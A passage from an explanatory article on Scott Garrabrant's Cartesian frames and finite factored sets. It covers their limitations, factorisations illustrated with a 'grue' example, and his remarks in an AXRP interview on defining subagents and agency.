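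Frames also contain no probabilities. The possibility of a meteor, however unlikely, takes away all the woman's control. Similarly, Savage's cook observes only what her lamp shows, not whether her egg is good, because the lamp sometimes errs. The matrix is the same whether the lamp is right 95 per cent of the time or 51 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work, and think adding utilities would be easier.

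The theory also assumes that every world in the matrix is possible. But an agent that is unsure about mathematics, such as a chess program that has not yet found the best move, may consider a contradictory world, like one in which a remote digit of π is different. Garrabrant calls extending frames to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem.

### From frames to factored sets

In the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant explains that a Cartesian frame assumes we can vary the agent's option and the environment's option independently. He wanted to derive this independence from something simpler, which led him to finite factored sets.

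A factorisation of a set of worlds is a group of variables whose combinations of values match the worlds one to one. In the two-row umbrella matrix, "umbrella or not" and "rain or sun" factorise the four worlds. The four-row matrix has eight pairs of options but only four worlds, so to include her policy as a variable we would need worlds detailed enough to record it.

Since the same worlds may have several factorisations, we need a way to tell which variables are basic. Garrabrant gives the example of a number that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. We could replace colour with "grue", which applies to green zeros and blue ones. To add some figures, suppose 80 per cent of zeros and 80 per cent of ones are blue, so number and colour are independent. Then 80 per cent of ones are grue but only 20 per cent of zeros are, so number and grue are correlated. This suggests that number and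 colour are the basic variables and grue is derived from them. The hope is to find the right variables from the data, whereas Pearl's causal graphs start with variables that somebody has already chosen.

In this setting, a player is a subagent of a team if we learn nothing more about the world from the player's choice once we know what the team did. For example, a team member's remarks in a private meeting affect outsiders only through what the team decides. Garrabrant expresses this with a non-probabilistic counterpart of statistical independence. He said on the AXRP podcast that he does not plan to work much with probability, so he sees its absence as less of a gap than the 2021 paper suggests.

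This definition is symmetric between the player and the world, so it would also count the world as a subagent of the team. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would prevent this. Garrabrant replied that he was trying to avoid making that choice, and said he was more confused about how to define agents than he had been before factored sets. He used to think of agency as a way for the future to affect the past, as when someone drives to the shop because she is going to eat later. Factored sets allow several notions of time, and he has what he calls a vague hope of identifying agents as systems whose own order of events differs from the physical order.
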